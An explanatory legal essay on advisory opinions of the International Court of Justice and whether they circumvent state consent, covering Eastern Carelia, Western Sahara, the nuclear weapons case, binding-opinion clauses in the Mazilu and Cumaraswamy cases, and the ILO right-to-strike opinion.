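# Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice on Weapons and Security, and Whether They Get Around State Consent

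## What an advisory opinion is and why it needs no state's consent

The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges decide lawsuits between states and give advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies. The Court can decide a lawsuit only if the states on both sides consent, so no government can bring the United States before it over the US nuclear arsenal unless the United States has agreed to let the Court decide. It can give an advisory opinion without any state's consent. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote and none has a veto, asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Three nuclear-armed states, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, urged the Court not to answer, but it did so in *Legality of the Threat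 or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

An advisory opinion is the Court's reply to a question from a UN body. It does not itself bind any state, and for some decades UN bodies rarely used their power to request one. The international lawyer Freya Baetens, introducing a 2023 panel published as *Pushing the Limits of the Judicial Function*, dated the revival of advisory opinions to the Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. According to Baetens, they have since become central to how states plan their litigation.

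### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to deal with a matter. The International Court of Justice gets its jurisdiction from its Statute, a treaty annexed to the UN Charter. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute, but this does not mean it has agreed to be sued. Under Article 36 of the Statute, a state must accept the Court's jurisdiction over a dispute by some further act.

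The Court's leaflet *The Court at a glance* lists three ways a state can accept its jurisdiction. Two states that already have a dispute can agree to submit it together. A state can join one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. Or it can make a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made one. The Statute calls jurisdiction under these declarations "compulsory", which is a little misleading, since no state has to make one and those that do can attach exceptions. According to a United Nations budget document of 2025, 74 of the 193 members have made one. They include the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, as its legal adviser Sally Langrish reminded the Assembly in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*.

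Cases of this sort are called contentious cases, and they end in judgments that are binding and, at least in theory, enforceable. A judgment is final, but under Article 59 of the Statute it binds only the parties, and only in that case. Under Article 94 of the Charter, every UN member undertakes to comply with a judgment against it. If it fails to, the other party may take the matter to the Security Council.

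Article 65 of the Statute creates the second kind of jurisdiction, under which the Court "may give an advisory opinion on any legal question" when an authorised body asks for one. It does not require any state's consent. Advisory proceedings have no claimant or defendant, and everyone who takes part is technically a non-party, as the legal scholar Yusra Suedi (2025) points out in *Advisory Proceedings*. The usual justification for not requiring consent starts from this lack of parties. On this view, consent protects a state from having a binding decision imposed on it, so it is not needed for an advisory opinion, which is not binding.

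### Who may ask

States cannot request an opinion themselves. During the Second World War, a committee of Allied lawyers wanted to let two or more states request one together, under certain conditions. Suedi writes that later drafters rejected the idea because they feared such requests would swamp the Court and distract it from more important duties. *Lawmaking through Advisory Opinions*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, explains that only bodies that cannot be parties to contentious cases may request opinions, so that opinions do not become a substitute for lawsuits.

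At the other extreme, the proposals from the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks conference, where the great powers drafted plans for the UN, would have let only the Security Council request advisory opinions. Under that rule, the Council's five permanent members could probably have used their vetoes to block most unwelcome questions about their own conduct. A committee of jurists in Washington then added the General Assembly.

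The result is Article 96, in Chapter XIV of the United Nations Charter. It lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask about "any legal question". Other UN organs and the specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities".

Because of this difference, the Court turned away a question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization in 1996 for lack of jurisdiction, on the same day that it answered the Assembly's. By contrast, a question about an agency's own treaty easily passes the scope test. In November 2023 the governing body of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, asked whether one of the ILO's treaties protects the right to strike. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International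 Court of Justice quickly found that the question was within the scope of the ILO's activities, since it plainly concerned the ILO's own convention. The judges held by ten votes to four that the treaty does protect the right to strike, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

The Assembly may also be limited to questions connected with its work, despite the words "any legal question". Several states argued for this limit in the nuclear weapons proceedings, but the Court declined to settle the point. The request would have passed with or without the limit, because the Charter gives the Assembly competence over any matter within the Charter's scope and mentions disarmament and the development of international law by name. The Assembly can only make recommendations on disarmament, but it may still request opinions on matters where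 it cannot give orders.

### From draft resolution to opinion

One or more states draft a resolution requesting an opinion and submit it to the Assembly. They must word the question carefully because Article 65 requires an exact statement of it. If the Assembly adopts the resolution, the UN Secretary-General sends it to the Court, followed by a dossier of relevant documents. The Assembly adopted the nuclear weapons resolution on 15 December 1994. The Court received it by fax on 20 December, and the next day the registrar, the Court's chief administrator, wrote to notify every state entitled to appear there.

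The judges then make an order naming the states and international organisations likely to have useful information and setting deadlines. In the nuclear case they invited all states and the UN. Twenty-eight states sent written statements by about June 1995, and these states could then comment in writing on one another's statements. The statements and comments stay confidential until the hearings, when the Court can publish them. Non-governmental organisations may also send in papers, but these do not enter the case file. They are kept in a designated place in the Peace Palace, where governments can read them and cite them like any other publication, as the Court explains in its guide to the procedure, *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023).

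Hearings are usual but not obligatory. In the nuclear weapons proceedings, twenty-two states spoke over two weeks in the autumn of 1995. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki wanted to tell the judges what the bombs did to their cities. The Court did not usually call witnesses in advisory proceedings, so, Suedi recounts, it suggested that they speak as members of Japan's delegation. The episode points to a weakness in the procedure. The Statute has articles on evidence for contentious cases but no equivalent for advisory ones. The Court can apply the contentious rules under Article 68, but it has been reluctant to seek out facts and prefers questions whose factual basis is sufficient and uncontested.

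A state can stay away, or take part and then leave, without stopping the proceedings. In the right-to-strike case, the United Kingdom withdrew its written statement in October 2024, and the United States withdrew its statement and comments in September 2025. The hearings opened as planned in October 2025.

After the hearings the judges deliberate in private and decide by majority, and the President has a casting vote if they split evenly. They read the opinion out in open court. Any judge who disagrees with the result or the reasoning can attach an opinion, and these often show how firm the majority was. In 1996 all fourteen judges attached a statement. Five wrote short declarations, three wrote separate opinions and six dissented at least in part. The Assembly had asked for that answer "urgently" and received it after almost nineteen months. The ILO also asked for an answer "urgently" and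 waited thirty months.

The opinion then goes back to the body that asked for it. What follows is political but has legal side effects. For example, on 20 May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to eight, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution backing the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change, according to UN Guyana's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*. The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the eight that voted against it.

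### The two gates

A request must pass two tests before the judges consider its substance, and one is jurisdiction. The requesting body must have authority to ask, the question must be a legal one and, if an agency is asking, the subject must fall within its field. A question is legal if judges can answer it on the basis of law, even if it has political overtones or its proposers had political motives. The Court added in 1996, quoting one of its older opinions, that an organisation may have a particular need for legal advice when political considerations are prominent.

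The Court also has discretion over whether to answer. Article 65 provides that it "may" give an opinion, and the judges have always read this as leaving them free to decline even when they have jurisdiction. But they have limited that freedom themselves. The Court regards an opinion as its contribution to the work of the UN, of which it is an organ, and holds that only "compelling reasons" could justify a refusal. In applying that test, it does not consider the political history of a request or how the votes were divided on the resolution making it.

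The Court has never drawn up a list of compelling reasons to refuse a request. In the right-to-strike case, one participant argued that the ILO ought to resolve the dispute through its own machinery, but the judges replied that the organisation did not have to exhaust its internal procedures first. The most serious candidate is the consent objection, the argument that an answer would in effect decide a state's dispute without its agreement. The Court accepts that this could be a reason to refuse, but it has never refused a request on discretionary grounds since it began work in 1946. Its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, turned down only one request, in 1923. Objecting governments can still argue for refusal, and the judges have to answer them in writing.

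### What "not binding" means

An advisory opinion does not bind states or even the body that requested it, as a President of the International Court of Justice noted in a speech. The exceptions come mainly from a few treaties whose parties have agreed in advance to treat an opinion as decisive.

But the rules that an opinion describes may already bind states. According to a Swiss government fact sheet, the opinion does not bind states directly, but the international law it interprets does. Similarly, a client who ignores a tax lawyer's letter still owes the tax.

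Some of those rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them. Others are customary international law, unwritten rules that the Statute describes as "a general practice accepted as law". For a custom to exist, states must generally behave in a certain way and must do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents as a courtesy, for example, but they refrain from arresting them because they believe the law forbids it. Evidence of belief is often hard to find, which is one reason Assembly resolutions matter. The climate resolution of May 2026 has no binding force, but Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) treats it as an affirmation by states of what they believe international law requires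 of them. States can vote for a resolution without acting on it, however, and belief without matching practice does not make custom.

Custom matters here because it can bind states that have signed no treaty. Much of humanitarian law, the law on how armed conflict may be conducted, is customary. It forbids methods of war that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, or that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. In the nuclear weapons case, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all told the Court that this body of law covers nuclear weapons. It bound them before the Court gave its opinion, and would have continued to bind them if the Court had declined to give one.

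An opinion can also influence other courts. Laurence Boisson de Chazournes, a Geneva law professor on Baetens's panel, cited a 2021 judgment by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that an opinion has an "authoritative nature" even though it lacks "binding character". The chamber reasoned that the Court's legal findings have as much authority in an opinion as in a judgment, because the same judges reach them with the same rigour. This authority is a reason to ask the Court for an opinion, but it also makes it harder to assure a state that never consented that the opinion won't harm it.

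A state can consent to a rule and, separately, to having a court judge how it applies. The nuclear powers had accepted the rules of humanitarian law, but three of them resisted having the Court say, at the request of other governments, what those rules meant for their weapons. On one view, they lost nothing they had a right to, because the opinion only clarified law that already bound them, and they had joined a UN whose Charter lets the Assembly request opinions. On the other view, an authoritative ruling on conduct that only a handful of states engage in is effectively a judgment, and the Assembly's request got around the consent that a lawsuit would have needed. Peter Tzeng, a practising lawyer on the same panel, warned that states might turn against the Court if it took up pending disputes in a way that circumvented consent. Which view fits a given opinion may depend on how settled the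 law was beforehand and how closely the question matched a particular state's dispute.

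## 1923 to 1975: how far a state's refusal can stop an opinion

In 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, a large Russian territory between Finland and the White Sea. Governments that want the present Court to decline a request have cited that refusal ever since. The Court has never rejected the precedent, but has always found that the new case was different.

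### The Eastern Carelia dispute

Finland broke away from Russia in 1917, and in the war that followed it took two Eastern Carelian districts, Repola and Porajärvi, under its protection. In October 1920 the two countries made peace at Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia. Under Articles 10 and 11 of the treaty, Finland gave the districts back and Russia was to attach them to an autonomous territory of Eastern Carelia. The treaty barely defined that autonomy. The Russian delegates gave the details in a declaration they put into the minutes at the signing, promising elected representatives with power to tax, the use of the local language in schools and government, and a local militia.

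Finland maintained that it had returned the two districts in exchange for the declaration, and that Russia had not kept its side of the bargain. Russia replied that its delegates had only been informing the Finns about an arrangement that already existed under Russian law, which would make Carelia an internal matter.

Finland took its complaint to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In January 1922 the League's Council offered to consider the matter if both sides agreed, but Russia declined. The international lawyer Philip Burton recounts in *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle* that Finland then proposed an advisory opinion to get round the impasse. The Council's rapporteur, Salandra, saw no obstacle to this, because advisory proceedings would have no "parties" in the strict sense. In April 1923 the Council asked whether the two articles and the declaration placed Russia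 under an international obligation to Finland.

Russia's foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, answered by telegram that the proceedings had no legal value and that his government would not take part. He added that he could not regard the League or its court as impartial, because most League members had not yet formally recognised the Soviet government.

### Why the Permanent Court declined

The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) refused to give an opinion that July, and four of its eleven judges disagreed. The majority gave several grounds, and how much the case protects a state today depends on which of them was decisive.

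One reason was the principle, which the judges called well established, that no state can be compelled without its consent to submit its disputes with other states to mediation, arbitration or any other peaceful settlement. Stated that broadly, the principle would protect any state that objected, whatever organisations it belonged to.

But in applying the principle, the judges relied on the fact that Russia was not a League member. Members had consented in advance to the League's procedures for settling disputes when they accepted its founding treaty, the Covenant. Non-members had not, so Article 17 required the League to invite them to accept those procedures for the particular dispute. Russia had refused the invitation. On this reasoning, the refusal limited the Council's authority to handle the dispute as much as the Permanent Court's authority to advise on it, and a League member in Russia's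 place might well have lost.

The judges saw a separate problem with the facts. They thought that whether the delegates at Dorpat had agreed to be bound by the declaration was a question of fact, and that they might need witnesses to answer it. With Russia absent, they doubted that they could gather enough material to reach a judicial conclusion, though they did not rule out fact-finding in advisory proceedings altogether. This ground does not necessarily depend on consent, since evidence can be missing even when a state consents, and public records may be enough when it refuses.

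Finally, the Permanent Court decided that it made little difference that its answer would be only advisory. The Council's question concerned the main point of the controversy, so answering it would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties". The consent objection, as governments argue it now, comes largely from that sentence. A few paragraphs earlier, however, the judges had said they did not need to settle whether a question about a pending dispute always requires the parties' consent, which is the point lawyers usually cite the case for.

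Burton attributes the ambiguity to disagreement among the judges. Citing the scholar Spiermann, he writes that Judges Moore and Anzilotti, and perhaps Judge Finlay, supported the broadest reading of the opinion. The League Council accepted the result but tried to confine it to the facts of the case, which Moore took as a thinly veiled rebuke. Moore later helped draft a condition for the United States to join the Permanent Court, under which the Court would give no advisory opinion on any dispute in which the United States "has or claims an interest". A conference of the Court's member states replied that *Eastern Carelia* already gave the United States enough protection.

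### Procedure and merits in 1950

The League adopted its requests for opinions unanimously, but the UN adopts them by majority. Burton points out that objections based on *Eastern Carelia* became regular as a result.

In the peace treaties they signed after the Second World War, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania promised to respect human rights. The United States and the United Kingdom, among others, accused them of breaking that promise. Under the treaties, if diplomacy failed to settle such a dispute, either side could demand a commission of three, with one member from each side and a third chosen by agreement or, failing that, by the UN Secretary-General. The three governments rejected the accusations and refused to appoint their members, so no commission could start work. In October 1949 the General Assembly asked the Court whether there were disputes to which the treaties' procedure applied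 and, if so, whether the three governments had to appoint their members.

Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania objected that no court could take up a legal question pending between states without those states' consent. None of the three was then a UN member, just as Russia had not been a member of the League. In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), the International Court of Justice replied that the objection confused lawsuits with advisory opinions. An opinion is not binding and goes to the UN body that requested it, not to the states, so no state, whether or not a UN member, could prevent one. The Court then held, by eleven votes to three, that the disputes existed and that the three governments were obliged to appoint their commissioners. The three judges in the minority would have declined to answer.

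This meant that the Court did not need a state's consent to have jurisdiction. But it still had discretion to decline, and it felt it had to explain why *Eastern Carelia*, in 1923, was different. It distinguished procedure from merits. The merits were the accusations themselves, such as whether Bulgaria had suppressed free speech, and the Assembly had not asked about those. It had asked only whether the dispute-settlement procedure applied. Any commissions set up under that procedure would remain free to decide on the accusations, and even on objections to their own jurisdiction. The Court therefore concluded that its answers could not compromise any party's legal position. In 1923, by contrast, the question had directly concerned the dispute between Finland and Russia.

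Burton calls the distinction between procedure and merits unstable, which seems fair. The three governments had refused to appoint commissioners on the ground that they had no legal duty to do so, and the Court held that they did. It thus answered a legal question in dispute between them and their accusers, though a smaller one than the dispute about human rights. The distinction works best where a treaty has already assigned the merits to another body, as these treaties had.

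### Western Sahara and the test for refusing

South Africa next relied on *Eastern Carelia* in a case about Namibia, which it had governed under a League mandate and refused to leave. In 1970 the Security Council asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence there had for other states. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the Court found the 1923 case "not relevant". The Charter bound South Africa, as a UN member, to accept that the Council could request opinions, and South Africa had also come to the hearings and argued the substance. The Council wanted advice on the effects of its own decisions and was not trying to settle a dispute between two states. South Africa's lawyers pointed out that the judges would still have to rule on disputed issues. The Court replied that states had disagreed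 about the law in practically every advisory case, and that they would not need its advice if they agreed.

Spain had a better argument four years later. Western Sahara was its colony on Africa's Atlantic coast, and since 1966 the Assembly had been calling for a referendum there. Morocco and Mauritania each claimed the territory as part of their historic lands. In September 1974 King Hassan II of Morocco proposed that Morocco and Spain take the matter to the Court together. Spain did not reply. Less than three months later the Assembly requested an advisory opinion on whether Western Sahara had belonged to no one when Spain colonised it and, if it had belonged to someone, what its legal ties then were with Morocco and with "the Mauritanian entity". The Assembly also urged Spain to postpone the referendum.

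Morocco had proposed taking its dispute with Spain to the Court, and Spain had refused. The General Assembly then put much the same issue before the Court by requesting an advisory opinion. Spain warned that if the Court allowed this, a majority in a political body could impose compulsory jurisdiction on any state. Spain could also cite the Court's decision in May 1975 to let Morocco choose an extra judge for the case, a right that exists only when a request concerns a legal question "actually pending between two or more States". In making that decision, the Court had found, at least provisionally, that there appeared to be a legal dispute between Morocco and Spain.

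The International Court of Justice's *Western Sahara* (1975) gave Spain more in principle than the three eastern European governments had got in 1950. The judges agreed that Spain had not consented to their deciding these questions, and that neither its abstention in the Assembly nor its appearance in The Hague counted as consent. They said that a state's refusal cannot remove the Court's jurisdiction but can make it improper for the Court to exercise that jurisdiction. Replying would be improper if it "would have the effect of circumventing the principle" that no state has to submit its disputes to judicial settlement without its consent.

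Judge Nagendra Singh welcomed this in a declaration but described the test slightly differently, as one of the intention or purpose behind a request. The difference could be important, because a test of purpose, unlike a test of effect, does not protect a state from a well-meant question that happens to decide its dispute. It protects the state only from a deliberate attempt to do so, which is hard to show before a court that disregards political motives.

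The International Court of Justice found that Spain's case did not meet this test. It gave five reasons, and later arguments about consent have mostly drawn on them.

- **Charter membership.** Spain had joined the UN and accepted the Court's Statute. It had thereby consented in general to the advisory jurisdiction, though not to these questions.
- **Where the dispute arose.** The judges traced the controversy to exchanges at the UN from 1958 onwards, when Spain described its African territories as provinces and Morocco told the Secretary-General that some of them were Moroccan. In their view it had not arisen independently between the two neighbours, and Hassan's proposal had not detached it from the UN's work on decolonisation.
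- **The Assembly's own need for advice.** The Assembly had to decide how Western Sahara should be decolonised. Spain objected that it had already chosen a referendum, so a history lesson would be useless. The judges answered that the Assembly still had some choice over forms and procedures.
- **Available facts.** The judges asked whether they had enough evidence to reach a judicial conclusion, whoever had supplied it. Spain, Morocco and Mauritania had all sent in extensive documents. Spain alone had filed eight volumes, which did not help its argument that the evidence might be too thin.
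- **Effect on present rights.** The questions concerned the period beginning in 1884. Nobody had asked the Court to say whether Spain was lawfully administering the territory in 1975, and the answers would leave its position as administering power untouched.

The Court's reasoning about where the dispute arose is probably the weakest. Two governments that claim the same land will usually say so at the UN eventually, and it is hard to see why raising the dispute there should make it any less a dispute between them. The point about present rights is stronger. Spain was preparing to let the inhabitants decide their future, so a finding about Moroccan authority in the 1880s would take little from it. The inhabitants had the most to lose, and the judges treated their right to self-determination as a basic assumption of the questions.

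The International Court of Justice (1975) voted thirteen to three to comply with the request. The judges held unanimously that the territory had not been ownerless. The Court also found some historical ties with Morocco and Mauritania, but none of territorial sovereignty, and none that could affect the population's right to decide its future. Judge Ignacio-Pinto would have refused to answer. He thought the questions' loaded wording led towards recognising Moroccan and Mauritanian sovereignty.

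### An invented border dispute

Suppose two UN members, Ostra and Velm, both claim a valley that Velm has governed for sixty years. Ostra relies on a boundary treaty of 1931. It proposes that the two states take the dispute to the Court together, and Velm refuses. Ostra then persuades a majority of the General Assembly to ask the Court, "Does the valley belong to Ostra under the treaty of 1931?"

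Velm's UN membership counts in favour of an answer, but only weakly, because nearly every state is now a member. Every other fact supports Velm's objection. The two governments have been arguing by letter for decades, and the UN has never dealt with the valley. The Assembly has no programme there, so it could use the answer only to press Velm to leave. The map attached to the treaty may be in Velm's archives, and Velm might not send it. Most importantly, to answer the question, the Court would have to say who owns the valley today. If the 1975 test has any force, the Court should decline.

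Suppose instead that Ostra was a colony before independence, and that the colonial power detached the valley and handed it to Velm. The Assembly condemned this at the time. Sixty years later it asks whether the decolonisation of Ostra was lawfully completed and what follows if it was not. The valley and the rival claims are the same, and an answer could harm Velm just as much. But the Assembly can now point to its own resolutions and its long-standing responsibility for decolonisation, and the main documents are in UN files. The effect on present rights is the only factor that still clearly favours Velm.

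The Court did not rank the considerations in *Western Sahara* or say what to do when they conflict like this. It did not need to, since it had found that all of them favoured answering. The states behind a request can also strengthen some of these considerations in advance, by getting the Assembly to debate a subject for a few years and then drafting the question around the Assembly's work. An objecting state can do less, because withholding evidence helps only if the judges cannot find what they need elsewhere.

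### Whether the safeguard is real

The Court has since applied the test to requests about Israel's wall in the West Bank and Britain's separation of the Chagos islands from Mauritius, and it answered both. It has never used its discretion to refuse a request, which suggests that the test has become a formality that doesn't affect whether the judges answer.

Burton, who wrote before the Chagos opinion, found that the Court had always endorsed the *Eastern Carelia* principle but never directly applied it, distinguishing it on broader and broader grounds. In his account, a UN body's interest in getting advice consistently outweighed the objecting state's interest. He also found that the Court kept hinting at limits and then going past them. In 1950 it relied on not touching the merits of a dispute, and in 1975 on the dispute having arisen within the UN, but governments could not count on either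 limit later. Apart from its general words about circumvention, the Court has never said what would make a request impermissible. The Assembly's remit is also so wide that its lawyers can nearly always find some function that an opinion would serve.

One can defend the safeguard without claiming that the Court refuses requests. Burton himself argues that people have looked for the wrong thing, and he reads *Eastern Carelia* mainly as an assertion of power, by which the judges established that they could refuse the body that asked. The Court keeps that power even though it has not yet had sufficient cause to use it. A record without refusals is not good evidence by itself that the safeguard is weak, because governments know the test and can draft their requests to pass it. None of the three requests that the Court answered between 1950 and 1975 was as close to a plain lawsuit as Ostra's question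 about the 1931 treaty. If the prospect of refusal keeps questions like that from reaching a vote, the safeguard has an effect that a record of refusals does not show.

The consent objection also seems to have influenced what the Court was willing to say. In 1950 the judges avoided the human rights accusations. In 1975 they read the questions as confined to the colonial period and declined to rule on how Spain had acquired the territory. In both cases they told the objecting states that an answer would not harm their legal position, and they kept the answer narrow enough to make that at least arguable. This gives objecting states real but limited protection, which depends on the question leaving room for a narrow answer.

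The sceptical reading has been the better forecast. A state that objects should expect the Court to answer anyway, and by 1975 it could no longer rely on absence, non-membership or a plain refusal to prevent an opinion. It could still argue about the scope of the question. Spain lost on whether the Court should reply, but the opinion did not affect its existing rights.

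## Since 1946: treaties that make advisory opinions binding

The opinions that governments objected to between 1950 and 1975 would not have bound them. Under a small group of treaties, however, states have agreed in advance to accept an opinion as binding, nearly always in disputes with international organisations.

Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties to a contentious case. If a government arrests a UN official, the UN cannot sue it there, and a government cannot sue the UN there either. But UN bodies can request advisory opinions, so some treaties provide for disputes between the UN and a state to be sent to the Court as a request for an opinion. Both sides promise to accept the opinion as binding.

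### Section 30 and the clauses like it

The model for these treaties is section 30 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which protects the UN's staff, premises and experts from national courts and police. If two member states disagree about the convention, they can go to the Court as ordinary litigants. If the UN and a member disagree, "a request shall be made for an advisory opinion on any legal question involved". The section ends: "The opinion given by the Court shall be accepted as decisive by the parties."

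A treaty clause that makes an advisory opinion "decisive" does not turn it into a judgment. The Court gives the same kind of opinion as it would in any other case, and the duty to follow it comes from the treaty. The Court took much the same view in 1956, when it considered a similar rule for reviewing staff disputes. It found that the rule went beyond the effect that the Charter and the Statute give to an opinion, but that it governed only the conduct of the body that had asked for the opinion and did not change how the Court worked. A state that ignores a "decisive" opinion therefore breaks the treaty containing the clause, but the other side cannot take the matter to the Security Council under Article 94 of the Charter, which covers only judgments.

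Later drafters adapted the idea to other disputes.

| Instrument | Dispute | Effect of the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 UN privileges convention, section 30 | The UN and a member state | "accepted as decisive by the parties" |
| 1947 specialised agencies convention, section 32 | A UN agency and a state | The same words |
| 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations, Article 66 | States and organisations, over whether a treaty breaks a fundamental rule of international law | "accepted as decisive by all the parties" |
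| 1988 UN drug trafficking convention, Article 32 | A regional body such as the European Union and a state | "regarded as decisive" |
| Statute of the ILO's staff tribunal, Article XII (until 2016) | An organisation and its employee | "binding" |

The 1947 convention can also work in a state's favour. A state that thinks an agency has abused a privilege can have the question sent to the Court, and if the judges agree, the state may withhold that privilege from the agency.

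All these procedures depend on an authorised body being willing to request an opinion. Under the 1988 convention, the European Union would have to find a UN member to approach the UN's Economic and Social Council, which would then have to make the request. The 1986 convention does let either side go to arbitration if the request is refused, but it cannot come into force until 35 states ratify it, and nearly forty years later too few had done so.

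### Employees who could not appeal

The most extreme use of binding advisory opinions was to review the judgments of staff tribunals. UN organisations are generally immune from national courts, so their employees take grievances to internal tribunals. The ILO's tribunal also hears cases from many other organisations. Until 2016, an organisation that lost before the ILO's tribunal could, on certain grounds, ask the International Court of Justice to review the judgment. Suedi describes these reviews as "in fact contentious cases" brought under the heading of advisory opinions, because neither the employee nor the organisation could appear before the Court as a party.

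The last one concerned Ana Teresa Saez García, a Venezuelan employee of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects in poor countries. She won her case over the loss of her job, and the Fund asked the Court to review it. The judges required the Fund to produce her employment contracts, using a power that the Statute gives them for lawsuits. In 2012 they unanimously upheld the tribunal's judgment, but they were unhappy with the procedure because Saez García could not have challenged the judgment, as the Fund did, if she had lost. The ILO abolished this review in 2016. The UN's own version had also let employees apply, through a committee that decided which cases to send to the Court, but the General Assembly ended it in 1995.

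### Mazilu: a state that had opted out

The first serious test of Section 30 involved a state that had refused to accept it. In 1985 a UN human rights body asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian member, to write a report on human rights and young people. He failed to appear in Geneva in 1987. Romania told the UN that he was ill after a heart attack, but Mazilu got letters out saying that the authorities had forced him to retire and would not let him travel.

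The UN regarded Dumitru Mazilu as one of its "experts on missions". Section 22 of the 1946 convention gives these experts the protection they need to work independently. Romania replied that an occasional rapporteur was not such an expert, and that even an expert had little protection in his own country before he set out on a journey.

Romania had joined the convention with a reservation, a statement by which a joining state excludes part of a treaty. Romania did not accept the compulsory procedure in section 30. It insisted that any request for an opinion needed the consent of every party to the dispute, and it refused to treat an opinion as decisive. China and Russia also have reservations to section 30.

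In May 1989 the Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether section 22 applied to Mazilu. The Council relied on the Charter in its resolution and did not mention section 30, so the Court held that Romania's reservation did not matter. A state can limit what it accepts under the privileges convention, but that limit cannot take away a power that the Charter gives to UN bodies. Because the Council had not asked for a decisive opinion, the Court did not have to decide how the reservation would have affected a request under section 30.

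The Court still had to apply the 1975 test and ask whether an answer would get around Romania's refusal to consent. It decided that an answer would not, because the Council had asked whether section 22 applied to Mazilu, not whether Romania had broken it. This distinction is close to the 1950 one between procedure and merits and has the same weakness, since in answering the Council's question the Court unanimously rejected Romania's main legal defence, that section 22 did not protect Mazilu at home.

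The Court gave the opinion on 15 December 1989. A week later the Romanian government fell, and Mazilu briefly became vice-president of the council that replaced it, so we don't know whether the old government would have heeded the opinion.

### Cumaraswamy: a state that had agreed

Malaysia had joined the same convention in 1957 without a reservation. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges. In 1995 a legal magazine quoted his comments on litigation in the Malaysian courts, and several companies sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, claiming very large damages. The UN Secretary-General found that Cumaraswamy had been speaking as rapporteur and was immune. Malaysia's foreign minister sent the trial court a certificate that left out this finding, and the courts let the first case continue.

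In August 1998 the Economic and Social Council again asked for an opinion, this time calling the matter a difference within the meaning of section 30. It also asked directly about "the legal obligations of Malaysia in this case". Malaysia disputed the immunity but acknowledged that the opinion would be decisive.

In April 1999, the Court held by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune from legal process over the interview. It said that national courts must presume the Secretary-General's finding on such immunity is correct, and can depart from it only for the most compelling reasons. Malaysia's government should have told its courts about the finding, and the courts should have decided the question of immunity before anything else. Malaysia also had to ensure that Cumaraswamy did not pay the legal costs, and to send the opinion to its courts so that they could respect his immunity.

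Malaysia sent the opinion to its courts. In July 2000, more than a year after the opinion was issued, the High Court in Kuala Lumpur relied on it to uphold Param Cumaraswamy's immunity and struck out one of the suits against him. Malaysia complied slowly, but it did so on an issue that governments usually regard as a matter for their own courts.

In 1975, the Court said that its answer would not affect Spain's present rights. It did not need to reassure Malaysia in this way, because Malaysia had agreed in 1957 to accept the Court's answer. The different wording of the request also helped, but a request about Romania's "legal obligations" would have been much harder to reconcile with the 1975 test.

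### The right to strike: "for decision"

Article 37 of the ILO Constitution is older than section 30 and less clear. It provides that any question or dispute about the interpretation of the Constitution or of an ILO convention "shall be referred for decision to the International Court of Justice". The ILO cannot be a party before the Court, so it refers questions by requesting advisory opinions. The Permanent Court answered six such requests between 1922 and 1932, only one of which concerned the meaning of a labour convention. The ILO did not use the procedure again until 2023.

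The dispute that revived it was about whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, which it does not mention. An ILO committee of experts had for decades read the convention as protecting that right. Employers' representatives, who run the ILO jointly with governments and workers, began to contest this reading in 1989. In 2012 the dispute stopped the work of the committee that discusses violations of ILO conventions. The employers argued that only the International Court of Justice could give a binding interpretation, but when the workers proposed asking for one, the employers opposed the proposal and suggested negotiating a new protocol instead. According to the ILO's request to the Court, the Governing Body voted to submit the question by 33 to 21, with two abstentions.

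Before the vote, the ILO's legal office held that the opinion would be binding. The background papers in the ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023) described an advisory opinion as having "binding effect under ILO constitutional theory and practice". They included a draft resolution acknowledging that the opinion would be "final and binding". A group of governments, including the United States, Canada and the members of the European Union, then proposed a different text that dropped "final and binding" and used the Constitution's phrase, "for decision".

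It is unclear whether the phrase "for decision" makes the Court's opinions binding on states. A question referred "for decision" would normally get an answer that settles it, and both the employers and the workers had long assumed that the Court's reading would be binding. But Article 37 has no equivalent of the last sentence of section 30, and the French text refers questions to the Court's *appréciation*, or assessment, which sounds less final. Article 37's second paragraph makes the Court's opinions binding on any tribunal that the ILO sets up to interpret conventions, and the drafters could have said the same about states. The Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* calls the opinion "non-binding but authoritative". The ILO office's view is reasonable, but it rests more on the organisation's practice than on the text.

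One participant raised an unusual form of the consent objection, telling the Court that an answer would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court replied that years of talks had failed and that it could not speculate about how an opinion would affect future talks. It also pointed out that the ILO's Constitution provides for such a referral. A state cannot opt out of Article 37 when it joins the ILO, so every member had accepted the procedure.

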